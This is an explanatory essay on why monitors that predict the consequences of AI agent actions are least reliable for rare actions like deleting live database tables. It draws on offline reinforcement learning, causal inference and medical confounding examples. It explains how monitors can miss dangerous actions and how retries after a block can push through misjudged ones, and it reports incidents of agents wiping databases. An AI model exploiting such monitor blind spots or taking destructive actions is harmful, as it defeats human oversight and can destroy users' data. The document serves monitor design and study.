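# Why monitors that predict the consequences of AI actions are least reliable on rare actions

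## Judging an action by its predicted consequences

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that let it run code, send messages or change files. Some of these actions cause irreversible damage, so developers often place a second system, a *monitor*, between the agent and its tools to check each action and flag or block dangerous ones. A monitor can use fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden commands. It can also predict what an action will lead to and block it if the likely result is bad enough.

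Prediction has an advantage over rules when an action causes harm several steps later, because the command itself may not look wrong. But a monitor that learns from records of past behaviour will have few examples of unusual actions, so its estimates for them may be poor. Mistakes on unusual actions can also do the most harm. How serious this weakness is depends on what the records contain and how much the monitor relies on them.

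### The predictor and the gate

At each step the agent is in some *situation*, written s, which covers everything the system has on record at that moment: the user's request, the messages and files so far, the state of the screen or the server. The agent proposes an *action*, a. Before anything runs, a *consequence predictor* takes s and a and estimates the probability of a bad *outcome*, which for simplicity can be just "harm" or "no harm". A gate then compares the estimate with a threshold C:

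block a if the estimated probability of harm given s and a is greater than C; otherwise run it.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study gates of this form and show how the estimate can come from two parts. One part gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and the other gives the probability that s′ is harmful:

P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(harm | s′), summed over all s′.

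A predictor that supplies the next state is a *world model*. The idea goes back to a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes as a controller with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier input-action pairs. An error in the world model is enough to make the gate fail, however well harm is defined. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a robot whose internal state stops tracking a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner picks it, and the robot may not have time to stop.

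Systems differ in how the monitor's judgment affects the agent. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the monitor labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent tries again from the same state. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which the forecast constrains the agent from weaker ones with no veto, where the agent receives the forecast only as extra information and may ignore it.

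The threshold C usually has to be low, because an agent takes many actions. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% chance of harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues saw this effect in a toy experiment. An agent chose among ten options up to 25 times per episode, and the episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a set level. They gave one gate the true probability of harm for every option, yet there were still many explosions at C = 0.1. There were almost none when C was low enough. A monitor with a low threshold must distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from a risk of one in fifty, and that takes a good deal of evidence about the action in question.

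### A coding agent and a database table

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its software. While tidying up after a database change, the agent finds a table that the current code doesn't seem to use, and proposes to delete it. The situation s includes the agent's instructions, the code it has read and the commands it has run. The action a is the deletion command. The outcome may be harmless, or a billing program stored elsewhere may lose the only copy of a table it reads once a month.

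The company has logs of many earlier sessions. In nearly all of them, a person or an older agent read files, edited code and ran tests. In a few, an engineer deleted a table. These engineers had generally asked a colleague or looked for a backup first, but the logs include the command and not any conversation that came before it.

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. A monitor has to judge an action together with its situation, because the deletion in the July case would have done little harm if the database had really been a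 test copy.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for the proportion of agent actions that are routine. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers' programs. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and the company's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which is much less serious than losing a database. The 0.8% figure is rough, because Claude itself assigned the labels and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand. Almost half of the calls also came from software engineering, and long sessions with many repeated edits weigh heavily in a sample of single calls. But even if the true share were several times higher, irreversible actions would still be a small minority, and deletions of database tables would be only a fraction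 of them.

### Fitting a predictor to logs

A log is a list of records (s₁, a₁, y₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ, yₙ), each containing a situation s, an action a and an outcome y, where y is 1 if harm followed and 0 if it did not. The *logging policy* is whatever chose the logged actions, whether a group of engineers, an older agent or a mixture. The *propensity* of an action a in situation s, written π₀(a | s), is the probability that the logging policy takes that action in that situation. An action is *off-policy* in a situation if the logging policy would rarely or never take it there. The same command can be routine in one situation and off-policy in another. For example, engineers delete temporary tables in a test database every day but almost never delete a customer table in the live one.

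To fit a predictor, developers take a flexible function f, usually a neural network, and adjust it until its average error on the log is as small as they can make it:

minimise (1/n) Σ (f(sᵢ, aᵢ) − yᵢ)², summed over all n records.

They often prefer another measure of error, such as the logarithmic loss, to the squared difference, but the ideal solution is the same. For every pair of situation and action, f should equal the share of matching records in which harm followed. For a pair that never occurs in the log, this share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the data do not directly constrain f. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note the corresponding limit in their setting, where transition probabilities exist only for state-action pairs with non-zero probability.

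The average also determines how much each mistake counts. On a long log it comes close to

Σ P(s) × π₀(a | s) × (error of f at s, a), summed over all situations and actions.

An error on an action therefore counts in proportion to how often the agent takes that action. If table deletions make up one record in a hundred thousand, a predictor can be wrong about all of them and its average error will hardly change. Testing the predictor on new records from the same source doesn't help much, because rare actions are just as rare there. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they tested forecasts on recorded agent sessions. The forecasts could be fairly accurate overall but detect the risky cases poorly.

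An estimate with a small weight can still be accurate. A neural network may generalize from deleted files, or from deletions in test databases, and predict well for an action that rarely appeared in its training data. It may also generalize wrongly, for instance by predicting that deletions are safe because most of the logged ones were. The average error is nearly the same in both cases, so developers can hardly use it to tell them apart.

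### What usually followed, and what would follow now

Even a predictor that fits the logs perfectly would estimate only how often harm followed when the logging policy took action a in situation s. A gate needs a different quantity, the probability of harm if the action were taken now because the agent proposed it.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two apart. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, compares two reports about a barometer. In one, somebody observes that it reads x. In the other, somebody reaches in and sets it to x. The observed reading is evidence about an approaching storm and the forced reading is not, although ordinary conditional probability would treat both as the same event, "the barometer reads x". Pearl therefore writes P(y | X = x) for seeing that X has the value x, and P(y | do(X = x)) for making X take that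 value. For a monitor the two quantities are:

P(harm | s, a): how often harm followed when this action occurred in this situation;

P(harm | s, do(a)): how likely harm is if the action is carried out in this situation regardless of why.

Both quantities are useful. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives the example of stained fingers, which help to predict lung cancer because they are a sign of smoking. An insurer could sensibly look at an applicant's fingers, but a doctor who scrubbed off the stain would not lower the patient's risk. Like the doctor, a monitor has to judge what an action will cause.

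The gap between the two comes from circumstances that affect the outcome and that the log does not record. Let z stand for such circumstances, for instance whether a usable backup of the table exists. Then

P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(harm | s, a, z) × P(z | s, a)

P(harm | s, do(a)) = Σ P(harm | s, a, z) × P(z | s),

with both sums over all values of z. Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, give the second formula in a version without s. The risk at each value of z is the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. In the first line they are the backup's chances in those cases where the logging policy went ahead and deleted the table. Engineers mostly went ahead when they knew of a backup, so the weight falls on the harmless cases. In the second line the weights are the backup's chances in situations of this kind generally. The second line fits the coding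 agent, which has only s to go on, so that its wish to delete the table is no evidence that a backup exists. A predictor with an excellent fit to the log would report a low risk, correctly for the engineers' deletions and too low for the agent's.

If s contained everything that had influenced the logging policy's choice, the two quantities would be equal. Pearl proves more generally that once one knows an action and all its direct causes, it makes no difference whether the action arose naturally or somebody forced it. Records that included the engineers' reasons would therefore make the two quantities equal. The statistician Philip Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, treats the log and the planned intervention as separate regimes, each with its own probabilities. Anyone who wants to use data from one regime to inform decisions in the other must justify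 an assumption that links them. The simplest such assumption is that the outcome depends on the action in the same way in both regimes, and Dawid warns that it will often be hard to justify.

Some recent designs for AI agents build in this distinction. Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, argues that "a tool call is not the same as an intervention" and proposes a checker that approves an action only if its causal effect can be worked out from the available data. In Rovai's worked example, which also concerns a database, an agent wants to add an index to a table, which may speed up searches. The checker first corrects for how heavily people read from and write to the table, because this traffic affects both the decision to add an index and the time saved. If an unrecorded factor may also affect both, the checker requests an experiment when the action uses few resources and can be undone, and otherwise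 abstains. Rovai's tests show that logs can make a harmful action look beneficial. They cannot show how often this happens in practice, because in the harshest test Rovai made the hidden cause strong enough to reverse the apparent effect.

A monitor can be asked about the consequences of an action and still lack the data to predict them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) design a predictor that can take queries about interventions, and a guardrail that withholds an output if its predicted harm exceeds the predicted harm of abstaining by more than a set margin. They state that their theorems do not establish whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

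### Where the records fall short

A predictor that relies on logs can fail on a rare action in three ways. The log may have no record of the action in a comparable situation, so the estimate is pure extrapolation. The log may have too few records to distinguish a small risk from a serious one. Or the records may come from special circumstances, like the deletions by engineers who had checked for a backup, and more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

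Many monitors of AI agents do not learn from such logs. The monitor in *OSGuard* is a language model that works from written instructions, and *SafePred* (2026), another guardrail for computer-using agents, relies on general language models for its forecasts. The training text of such models includes database manuals and accounts of lost data, so a model may judge a deletion command well even if the company's own logs contain no example of one. Some rare actions, such as erasing the only copy of the customer records, are plainly harmful and take little evidence to judge. But a model cannot learn from a manual whether this particular table has a backup, or which program will try to read it at the end of the month. Experiments are needed to show how far monitors of this kind share the weaknesses of a predictor fitted to logs.

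## What logs can and cannot show about rare actions

Collecting more logs helps a monitor predict the consequences of a rare action if the logging policy sometimes takes that action, however seldom, but more logs of the same kind do not help if the policy never takes it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term *identifiability* in 1949 for problems like the latter, which more data of the same kind cannot solve. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) quotes his distinction between errors that come from having too few observations and limits that would remain with infinitely many.

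### Two environments with the same log

In the coding agent example, suppose the engineers have never deleted the table of customer invoices in the live database, and imagine two versions of the company's systems that differ only in a nightly job the logs do not cover. In the *protected* version, the job copies the invoices to another server. In the *unprotected* version, the job skips that table because of a spelling mistake in its settings, and nobody has noticed. Deleting the table would do no lasting harm in the protected version but would destroy the invoices in the unprotected one.

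In either version, if we treat the records as independent, the probability of a particular log is

P(log) = Π P(sᵢ) × π₀(aᵢ | sᵢ) × P(yᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ), multiplied over all n records.

The two versions differ only in the probability of harm after somebody deletes the invoice table. That probability enters the product only if some record contains the deletion, and no record does. Any possible log, however long, is therefore equally probable under both versions. Someone who began with even odds between the two versions would still have even odds after reading the whole log.

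Any predictor that relies on the log alone must be off by at least one half in one of the two versions. Because the log is the same in both, the predictor gives the same estimate, f, of the probability of harm. The true probability is 0 in the protected version and 1 in the unprotected one. The errors are therefore f and 1 − f, which add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. This is true however the predictor computes f, so a larger network would not help.

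Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, call such environments observationally equivalent. They define a quantity g as identifiable, given a set of candidate environments, if it has the same value in any two candidates that produce the same distribution of logs:

P₁(logs) = P₂(logs) implies g(P₁) = g(P₂).

Whether the risk is identifiable depends on the set of candidates as well as the log. If somebody checks the other server and finds the invoices there, that rules out the unprotected version and makes the risk identifiable, even though the log has not changed. Without such outside knowledge, the data give only a range of possible values for the risk.

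### The overlap condition

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the new agent proposes action a in situation s. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, gives the condition that most methods for learning from logs rely on:

if π(a | s) > 0, then π₀(a | s) > 0, for every situation s.

*Overlap*, also called *positivity*, means that the agent proposes only situation-action pairs in the logging policy's *support*, the set of pairs that the policy takes with probability above zero. If an action falls outside the support, we cannot determine its outcome from the logs. The situation must also occur in the logs, which is doubtful for an agent with new tools. Even with overlap, an unrecorded circumstance, such as whether a backup existed, can bias the estimate.

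Overlap often fails. Tamano mentions clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for certain patients, and advertising systems that show some advertisements only when set criteria are met. A company creates the same gap when it gives nobody permission to delete live tables.

The absence of an action from a log does not prove that overlap fails. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, illustrate this with a table of people sorted by two characteristics. In one group, all 15 people took the action under study, so there is no record of what happens to such people without it. The table fits a population in which members of this group cannot go without the action. It also fits one in which 1% of them do, because a sample of 15 would then have an 86% chance (0.99¹⁵) of including no exceptions. A larger sample would eventually include exceptions, but only if the population has any.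 Researchers need background knowledge to tell which case they are in. The company might get it simply by reading the permission settings.

A propensity barely above zero satisfies the condition as written, but the estimate may still be useless. Zivich and colleagues therefore use a stricter version with a floor, π₀(a | s) ≥ ε > 0. *What can be estimated?* (2019) makes the more general point that an identifiable quantity may be so sensitive to tiny errors in the measured distribution that nobody can estimate it reliably. According to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), collecting more data in the same way is enough when the uncertainty comes from a small sample, but changing how the data is collected is more practical when it comes from actions that the logging policy hardly explores.

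### Rare actions and the average error

Now suppose that engineers do delete live tables, and that these deletions make up a share p of the log. Measure the predictor's error on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average error e over the whole log is then

e = p × (error on deletions) + (1 − p) × (error on everything else).

Suppose a predictor's average error is e, on a scale from 0 to 1, and deletions make up a fraction p of actions. If the predictor makes all its mistakes on deletions, its error on them is e/p, which can be as high as 1. When 1 in 10,000 actions is a deletion, being completely wrong about deletions adds only 0.0001 to the average error. To be sure from the average alone that the error on deletions is at most 0.1, developers would need an average error of at most 0.00001.

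An ordinary test would not detect the problem. Suppose the predictor mislabels 2% of records and developers test it on 100,000 new ones. Chance typically moves the measured error rate by about √(0.02 × 0.98 / 100,000), or 0.0004, which is four times the most that errors on deletions can add. Developers can avoid this by measuring the error rate on deletions separately, but then they have only about ten records.

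### Thirty harmless deletions

Suppose the company has records of 30 such deletions, and no harm followed any of them. If the true harm rate were r, the probability of 30 harmless deletions in a row would be (1 − r)³⁰. This falls to 5% when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. At 95% confidence, the true harm rate could therefore still be that high.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend using 3/n as a shortcut for this calculation when n, the number of cases, is more than 30. They wrote for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels, and at 99% the 3 becomes roughly 4.6.

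A gate with a low threshold needs far more than 30 records. It takes about 150 harmless deletions to rule out a harm rate of one in fifty, and about 3,000 to rule out one in a thousand. If deletions make up one record in 10,000, the log must contain 1.5 million records in the first case and 30 million in the second. A large provider may have that many, but the records also have to come from comparable situations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups of patients, such as an age group, but only the cases in the subgroup count. If just 5 of the 30 deletions were in a live database, the upper limit on the harm rate for live databases is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%.

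These are upper limits rather than estimates, and the true rate may well be zero. The same review warns that the rule can make some side effects look more frequent than they are. A monitor that blocked every action whose upper limit exceeded its threshold would block many harmless rare actions. The calculation also assumes that the next deletion resembles the recorded ones, which is doubtful if the engineers checked for backups and the agent did not.

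### What happens when a planner trusts the model

An agent that uses a learned model to choose its actions may come to favour the actions that the model gets wrong. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives a formal example. An agent starts in a region of situations S₁. If it keeps taking action a₁, it reaches a second region, from which it can reach a place where it earns a reward of 1 at every step. Action a₂ leads to a region S₃, where every action brings a negative reward.

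The logging policy takes a₂ with probability at most ε. When ε is small enough, the log contains hardly any visits to S₃, so the model's errors there have almost no effect on its training loss. In the example, the model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to part of S₃. The best plan according to the model is then to take a₂ every time, but in the real environment this plan does worse than the policy that produced the log.

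Delgrange and colleagues chose the false reward by hand to show the mechanism, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. If the model had instead made S₃ look worse than it is, the planner would have avoided it and the error would have done no harm. Because a planner favors actions that the model overrates, even a model whose errors are balanced on average can mislead it. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same effect in control systems, where a model may greatly overestimate how good the results will be in regions where it has few data, and the planned policy then heads for those regions. A monitor can suffer a milder version if the agent may try again after a block, as in *OSGuard*, because the action that finally gets through is one that the monitor rates as safe, rightly or wrongly.

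Delgrange and colleagues' remedy is to keep the new policy close to the old one. Their guarantee requires, among other conditions, that no action become more likely by a factor of 1/γ or more, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the limit is a factor of about 1.01, whereas always taking a₂ multiplies its probability by at least 1/ε. Their algorithm can work with such small steps because it collects fresh data after each one. A company that puts a new agent behind a monitor trained on old logs may be making a much larger change in policy all at once.

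### Concentrability

*Concentrability* measures the size of that jump. Let d(s, a) be the share of the new agent's steps that it spends taking action a in situation s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of that pair in the log. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines the coefficient as the worst ratio between the two:

C = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a), over all situations and actions.

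It enters error bounds in a simple way. The average error that the new agent will meet is

Σ d × error = Σ (d/μ) × μ × error ≤ C × Σ μ × error,

and so it is at most C times the average error on the log. Suppose deletions make up 0.01% of the log and 1% of the new agent's actions, and no other action has a worse ratio. Then C is 100, and an average error of 0.0001 on the log can grow to 0.01 in use. If the agent takes an action that the log lacks entirely, C is infinite and the bound gives no assurance at all.

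Over several steps the ratio can get worse, because one unusual action may lead into a whole series of situations that the logging policy never reached. Ross and Bagnell prove a bound for policies that a planner derives from a learned model. Apart from a term for imperfect planning, the new policy costs at most this much more than any policy one compares it with:

(C_new + C_comparison)/2 × H × (average model error on the log),

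where H = γ × (range of costs) / (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, H is 90, although the total discounted cost can never exceed 10. Even with both coefficients at 1, a model error above 0.11 makes the bound empty. With both at 100, an error of 0.0011 is already too much. Ross and Bagnell also show that the bound is tight, which means that there are systems in which things really do go this badly. Most systems will do better than their worst case.

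The amount of data needed also depends on C. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove guarantees in which the required number of records grows in proportion to C. Their version of C has to cover every policy the agent could follow. They also show that a well-chosen log cannot always keep C small. Their example is a tree of decisions in which every final position pays off with probability one half, except one that pays off slightly more often. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, the tree has ten billion final positions to search. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, similarly found that even the best logging policy fixed in advance can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length, unless there are few distinct situations.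 Methods that adapt their exploration to what they have seen avoid this growth.

These results may matter less to someone who only wants to find a good policy. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) describes a choice between two options in which the logging policy nearly always takes the good one. C is huge for any policy that picks the bad option, but a learner can stick to the good one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof that it is enough for the log to cover the best policy.

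A monitor can't choose which actions it judges, because the agent proposes them. It can refuse every unfamiliar action, but then it also stops harmless new ones. The relevant coefficient, C, compares the agent's proposals with the log, and the monitor's developers control neither. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with fixed data, "coverage is inherited, not constructed". *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that evaluating a policy can take an impractical number of records even when C is modest and the set of candidate functions includes the correct one.

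### When absence is evidence

In the example of the invoices, the engineers behaved identically in both versions of the company. But real engineers often know which tables are dangerous to delete and leave those alone. When they do, an action's absence from the log is evidence that the action is dangerous.

Suppose that one in ten old tables is dangerous to delete. Engineers delete a safe one in 1% of their maintenance sessions and a dangerous one in only 0.01%. A particular table has survived 300 sessions. A safe table would survive that many with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a dangerous one with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this table is dangerous has risen from 10% to

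(0.1 × 0.97) / (0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 68%.

Medicine has many such cases. Zivich and colleagues mention penicillin, which doctors give to patients with a known allergy only by mistake. Anyone who saw only the prescriptions could guess from the lack of them for these patients that the drug was unsuitable for them.

The guess depends entirely on why the action is missing, which the log alone rarely shows. If the engineers left the table alone because they lacked permission or had no reason to touch it, they would have been as likely to leave a safe table alone as a dangerous one, and the probability stays at 10%. Similarly, an advertisement that a system never shows to some group is probably not dangerous to them.

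A predictor trained to minimise average error does not use this evidence, because a pair without records adds nothing to the average. The engineers' caution can even cause the predictor to underestimate the risk of deletions, because the ones they did carry out were mostly harmless.

### When a rare action is easy to predict

The argument from two environments fails if there is good reason to exclude one of them. There often is, because different situations obey the same rules. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) notes that a function can be identifiable even where there are no data if it belongs to a restricted class, such as smooth functions. If the time to copy a table is proportional to its size, a few measurements on small tables are enough to predict the time for an enormous one.

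The restriction is an extra assumption, and it may be wrong. Zivich and colleagues point out that flexible machine learning methods also need such restrictions, although these can be hard to notice. Their example is a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, used to estimate propensities from their table. The result depended on the minimum number of people required at each end point of a tree, a setting that the data did not determine. With a minimum of ten, the estimates were close to those of a simple standard model. With a minimum of five, the forest could return a probability of zero for the group with the missing records, and the calculation then failed because it divided by zero.

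Shared structure can also keep the concentrability coefficient C small. Chen and Jiang consider environments with few hidden states but any number of observations, such as camera pictures of a small grid. In these environments, there is always some data distribution for which C is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions. Suppose the consequences of a database command depend only on whether a backup exists and whether another program reads the table. Then there are four hidden states, and with ten commands C need not exceed 40, however varied the sessions look. But the log must contain a suitable mix of cases, and the predictor must be able to work out the hidden state from what it observes.

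For this reason, some researchers take the candidate models into account when they measure coverage. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) defines a coefficient that weights models by how plausible they are after seeing the data. This coefficient can be finite even if the log has gaps. Roughly, when all the plausible models agree about an action, it matters little that nobody has tried it.

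Tamano's method for missing actions instead uses the earlier history of each case. Doctors may never give a treatment to patients in a certain condition, but they may have given it to others with the same history whose condition has since developed differently. Tamano proves that the log can then still give an unbiased estimate of how well a new policy would do, provided that the outcome model's error does not vary with the present condition once the history and treatment are fixed. This assumption would fail for a newly discovered penicillin allergy that the model handles badly, because the error would differ between patients with the allergy and others with the same history and treatment.

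The logs support a confident prediction that the coding agent's command will delete the rows from the live database, because the command works the same way in test databases, where engineers use it every day. But records of test deletions may contain no information about whether some other program still needs the live rows.

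## Confounding by indication in recorded outcomes

Doctors usually give a treatment to the patients who need it most. The treated patients in hospital records are therefore often sicker than the untreated ones, and they may die more often even if the treatment helps. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*, where an indication is a medical reason to treat. The bias arises because the reasons for taking an action also affect its outcome. A company's logs have the same problem if engineers choose their actions for reasons the logs leave out.

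### Treatment and need

*Confounding and indication for treatment in evaluation of drug treatment for hypertension* (Grobbee and Hoes, 1997) illustrates the bias with mock advice, such as refusing anti-inflammatory drugs because people who don't take them have less arthritis. It also discusses a real dispute over how far to lower blood pressure. In a study of men born in 1914, those treated for high blood pressure whose diastolic pressure (the lower of the two readings) was below 90 had almost four times the heart attack risk of the other men. The researchers concluded that doctors should not lower the pressure that far.

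Grobbee and Hoes suggest that diseased arteries may have caused both the low readings and the heart attacks. After adjustment for 13 characteristics, including earlier heart attacks and smoking, the treated men as a group still had a 90% higher risk than the rest. That difference is not by itself a reason to leave high blood pressure untreated. In a trial with older patients, treatment lowered the average diastolic pressure from 77 to 68, and deaths from heart disease fell.

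*Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* reports that men in Finland who took diuretics, drugs that make the body shed water, died of prostate cancer at 2.6 times the rate of men who did not. The ratio was highest, at 3.2, among men who had taken a low dose for a year or less before the end of the study. A drug that caused these deaths would probably do the most harm at high doses over many years. The pattern fits better with doctors prescribing diuretics to men who were already very ill.

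The problem is familiar to researchers who work with medical databases. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*, a review of 117 articles, found that 38 discussed confounding by indication, more than discussed any other specific kind of bias.

### Asthma in the pneumonia records

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, they fitted eight kinds of model to the records of 9,847 patients from 78 American hospitals, then tested the models on another 4,352 patients, of whom about 11% had died. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% had died.

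One of the eight methods produced rules that a doctor could read. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) report in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that the clinicians wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients labelled "low risk". One set of rules achieved this, giving the label to 1,521 of the test patients, of whom 15 had died.

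*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) later described a rule from this project that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The rule looked absurd because asthma is a lung disease, but it matched the records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general. A system that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied them that treatment.

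Caruana and colleagues don't report how many asthma patients went to intensive care. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma when their pneumonia was still mild, which would lower their death rate in hospital even without special treatment.

The project's neural networks were more accurate than the rules, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that error, but they had no way to find others like it. For example, pregnant women might also have appeared to be at low risk because they received especially intensive care. Logistic regression, a simpler model, had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the researchers preferred it because they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

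Testing on more patients from the same hospitals could not have revealed the mistake. Those patients had received the same kind of care, so the asthma pattern would have made the predictions more accurate. The records also contained no patients treated at home, so Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthma patients are the obvious exception. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have settled the question, but Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical because some severely ill people would have had to stay at home. They instead proposed giving the finished tool to some doctors and not others, and comparing how the two groups' patients fared.

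Whether the model is wrong depends on its use. In his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana called the original pneumonia model a good one for health insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) explains that models which ignore treatment give wrong probabilities once doctors treat new patients differently from those in the records. It discusses predicting instead the risk a patient would face without treatment. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) points out that researchers can estimate this risk only if some patients in the data went untreated.

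### Sicker patients with lower predicted risk

The asthma pattern still appears when researchers analyse the same records with newer methods. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted an additive model, which has the form

log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(creatinine) + …

with one term for each recorded factor. The fitting procedure can give each f almost any shape, and a doctor can look at the curves one at a time. With the other recorded factors held fixed, asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. For a patient with an 11% risk, a 20% reduction in the odds brings the risk down to about 9%. Lengerich and colleagues report that these effects did not depend on the type of model. But because the patients are the same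 ones that Cooper and colleagues studied, this is not independent confirmation.

Lengerich and colleagues also analysed newer intensive care data, including 76,540 hospital stays in the MIMIC-IV database. One factor they examined was creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels, between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre, and fell at higher levels. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. The researchers conclude that this treatment probably lowered the risk for patients with the highest readings, and that patients with lower readings might benefit from it too.

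The match between the two curves supports this explanation but does not prove it. People with long-standing kidney failure can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, which could also explain why the risk falls. Lengerich and colleagues say researchers would need to follow new patients to establish the cause.

They also used simulations to show how treatment rules affect recorded risk. If doctors treat everyone above a fixed cut-off and nobody below it, the recorded risk can drop suddenly at the cut-off. If they follow the cut-off loosely, the risk rises to a peak and then declines. A company's logs could show the same patterns. Suppose it requires a second engineer to approve any deletion of a table with more than a million rows. Harm may then be rarer just above a million rows than just below, and a predictor trained on the logs would rate large tables as safer to delete. An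 abrupt change in recorded harm at a round number suggests that the records reflect a precaution.

### A simulation with a known answer

This bias is hard to measure in real records because nobody knows the true effect of the treatment. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated patients so that they could set the effect themselves. They based the patients' risks of death on those of people on ventilators in American veterans' hospitals, and made treatment more likely for patients at higher risk.

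In the version with low confounding, patients with a 15% risk of death received the treatment 30% of the time, and patients with a 75% risk received it 60% of the time. In the version with high confounding, the treatment rates for these patients were 15% and 85%. Some of the simulated treatments had no effect on survival. Others multiplied the odds of death by 0.8 or 0.6. A factor of 0.6 reduces a 35% risk of death to 24%.

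A plain comparison of treated and untreated patients gave badly wrong answers:

| True odds ratio | Measured, low confounding | Measured, high confounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio above 1 suggests harm. So a treatment that saved many lives appeared useless in one version and dangerous in the other.

Researchers normally try to correct for such differences with a score for how ill each patient is. Sjoding and colleagues created scores of varying quality by adding random errors to the true risks. They measured quality by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5. With an AUROC of 0.70, about half of the simulated studies with 1,000 patients showed significant harm from a treatment that did nothing when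 confounding was low, and nearly 90% did when it was high.

Larger studies reported false harm more often, because a larger sample shrinks the margin of error around the wrong value. With 10,000 patients, the share of studies that reported false harm rose quickly to 100% as the score became less accurate.

An AUROC of 0.76 was generally enough to prevent these mistakes. In a second simulated population, where most patients would clearly live or die, large studies with high confounding needed an AUROC of 0.85. That was about the AUROC of the true risks in this population, so the correction had to be almost perfect.

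Sjoding and colleagues stress that their simulations do not show that any particular medical study is wrong. They chose the strength of the confounding. Still, the low-confounding version does not seem extreme, since the sickest patients were only about twice as likely to receive the treatment as the healthiest.

### A miss: deletions after an unrecorded check

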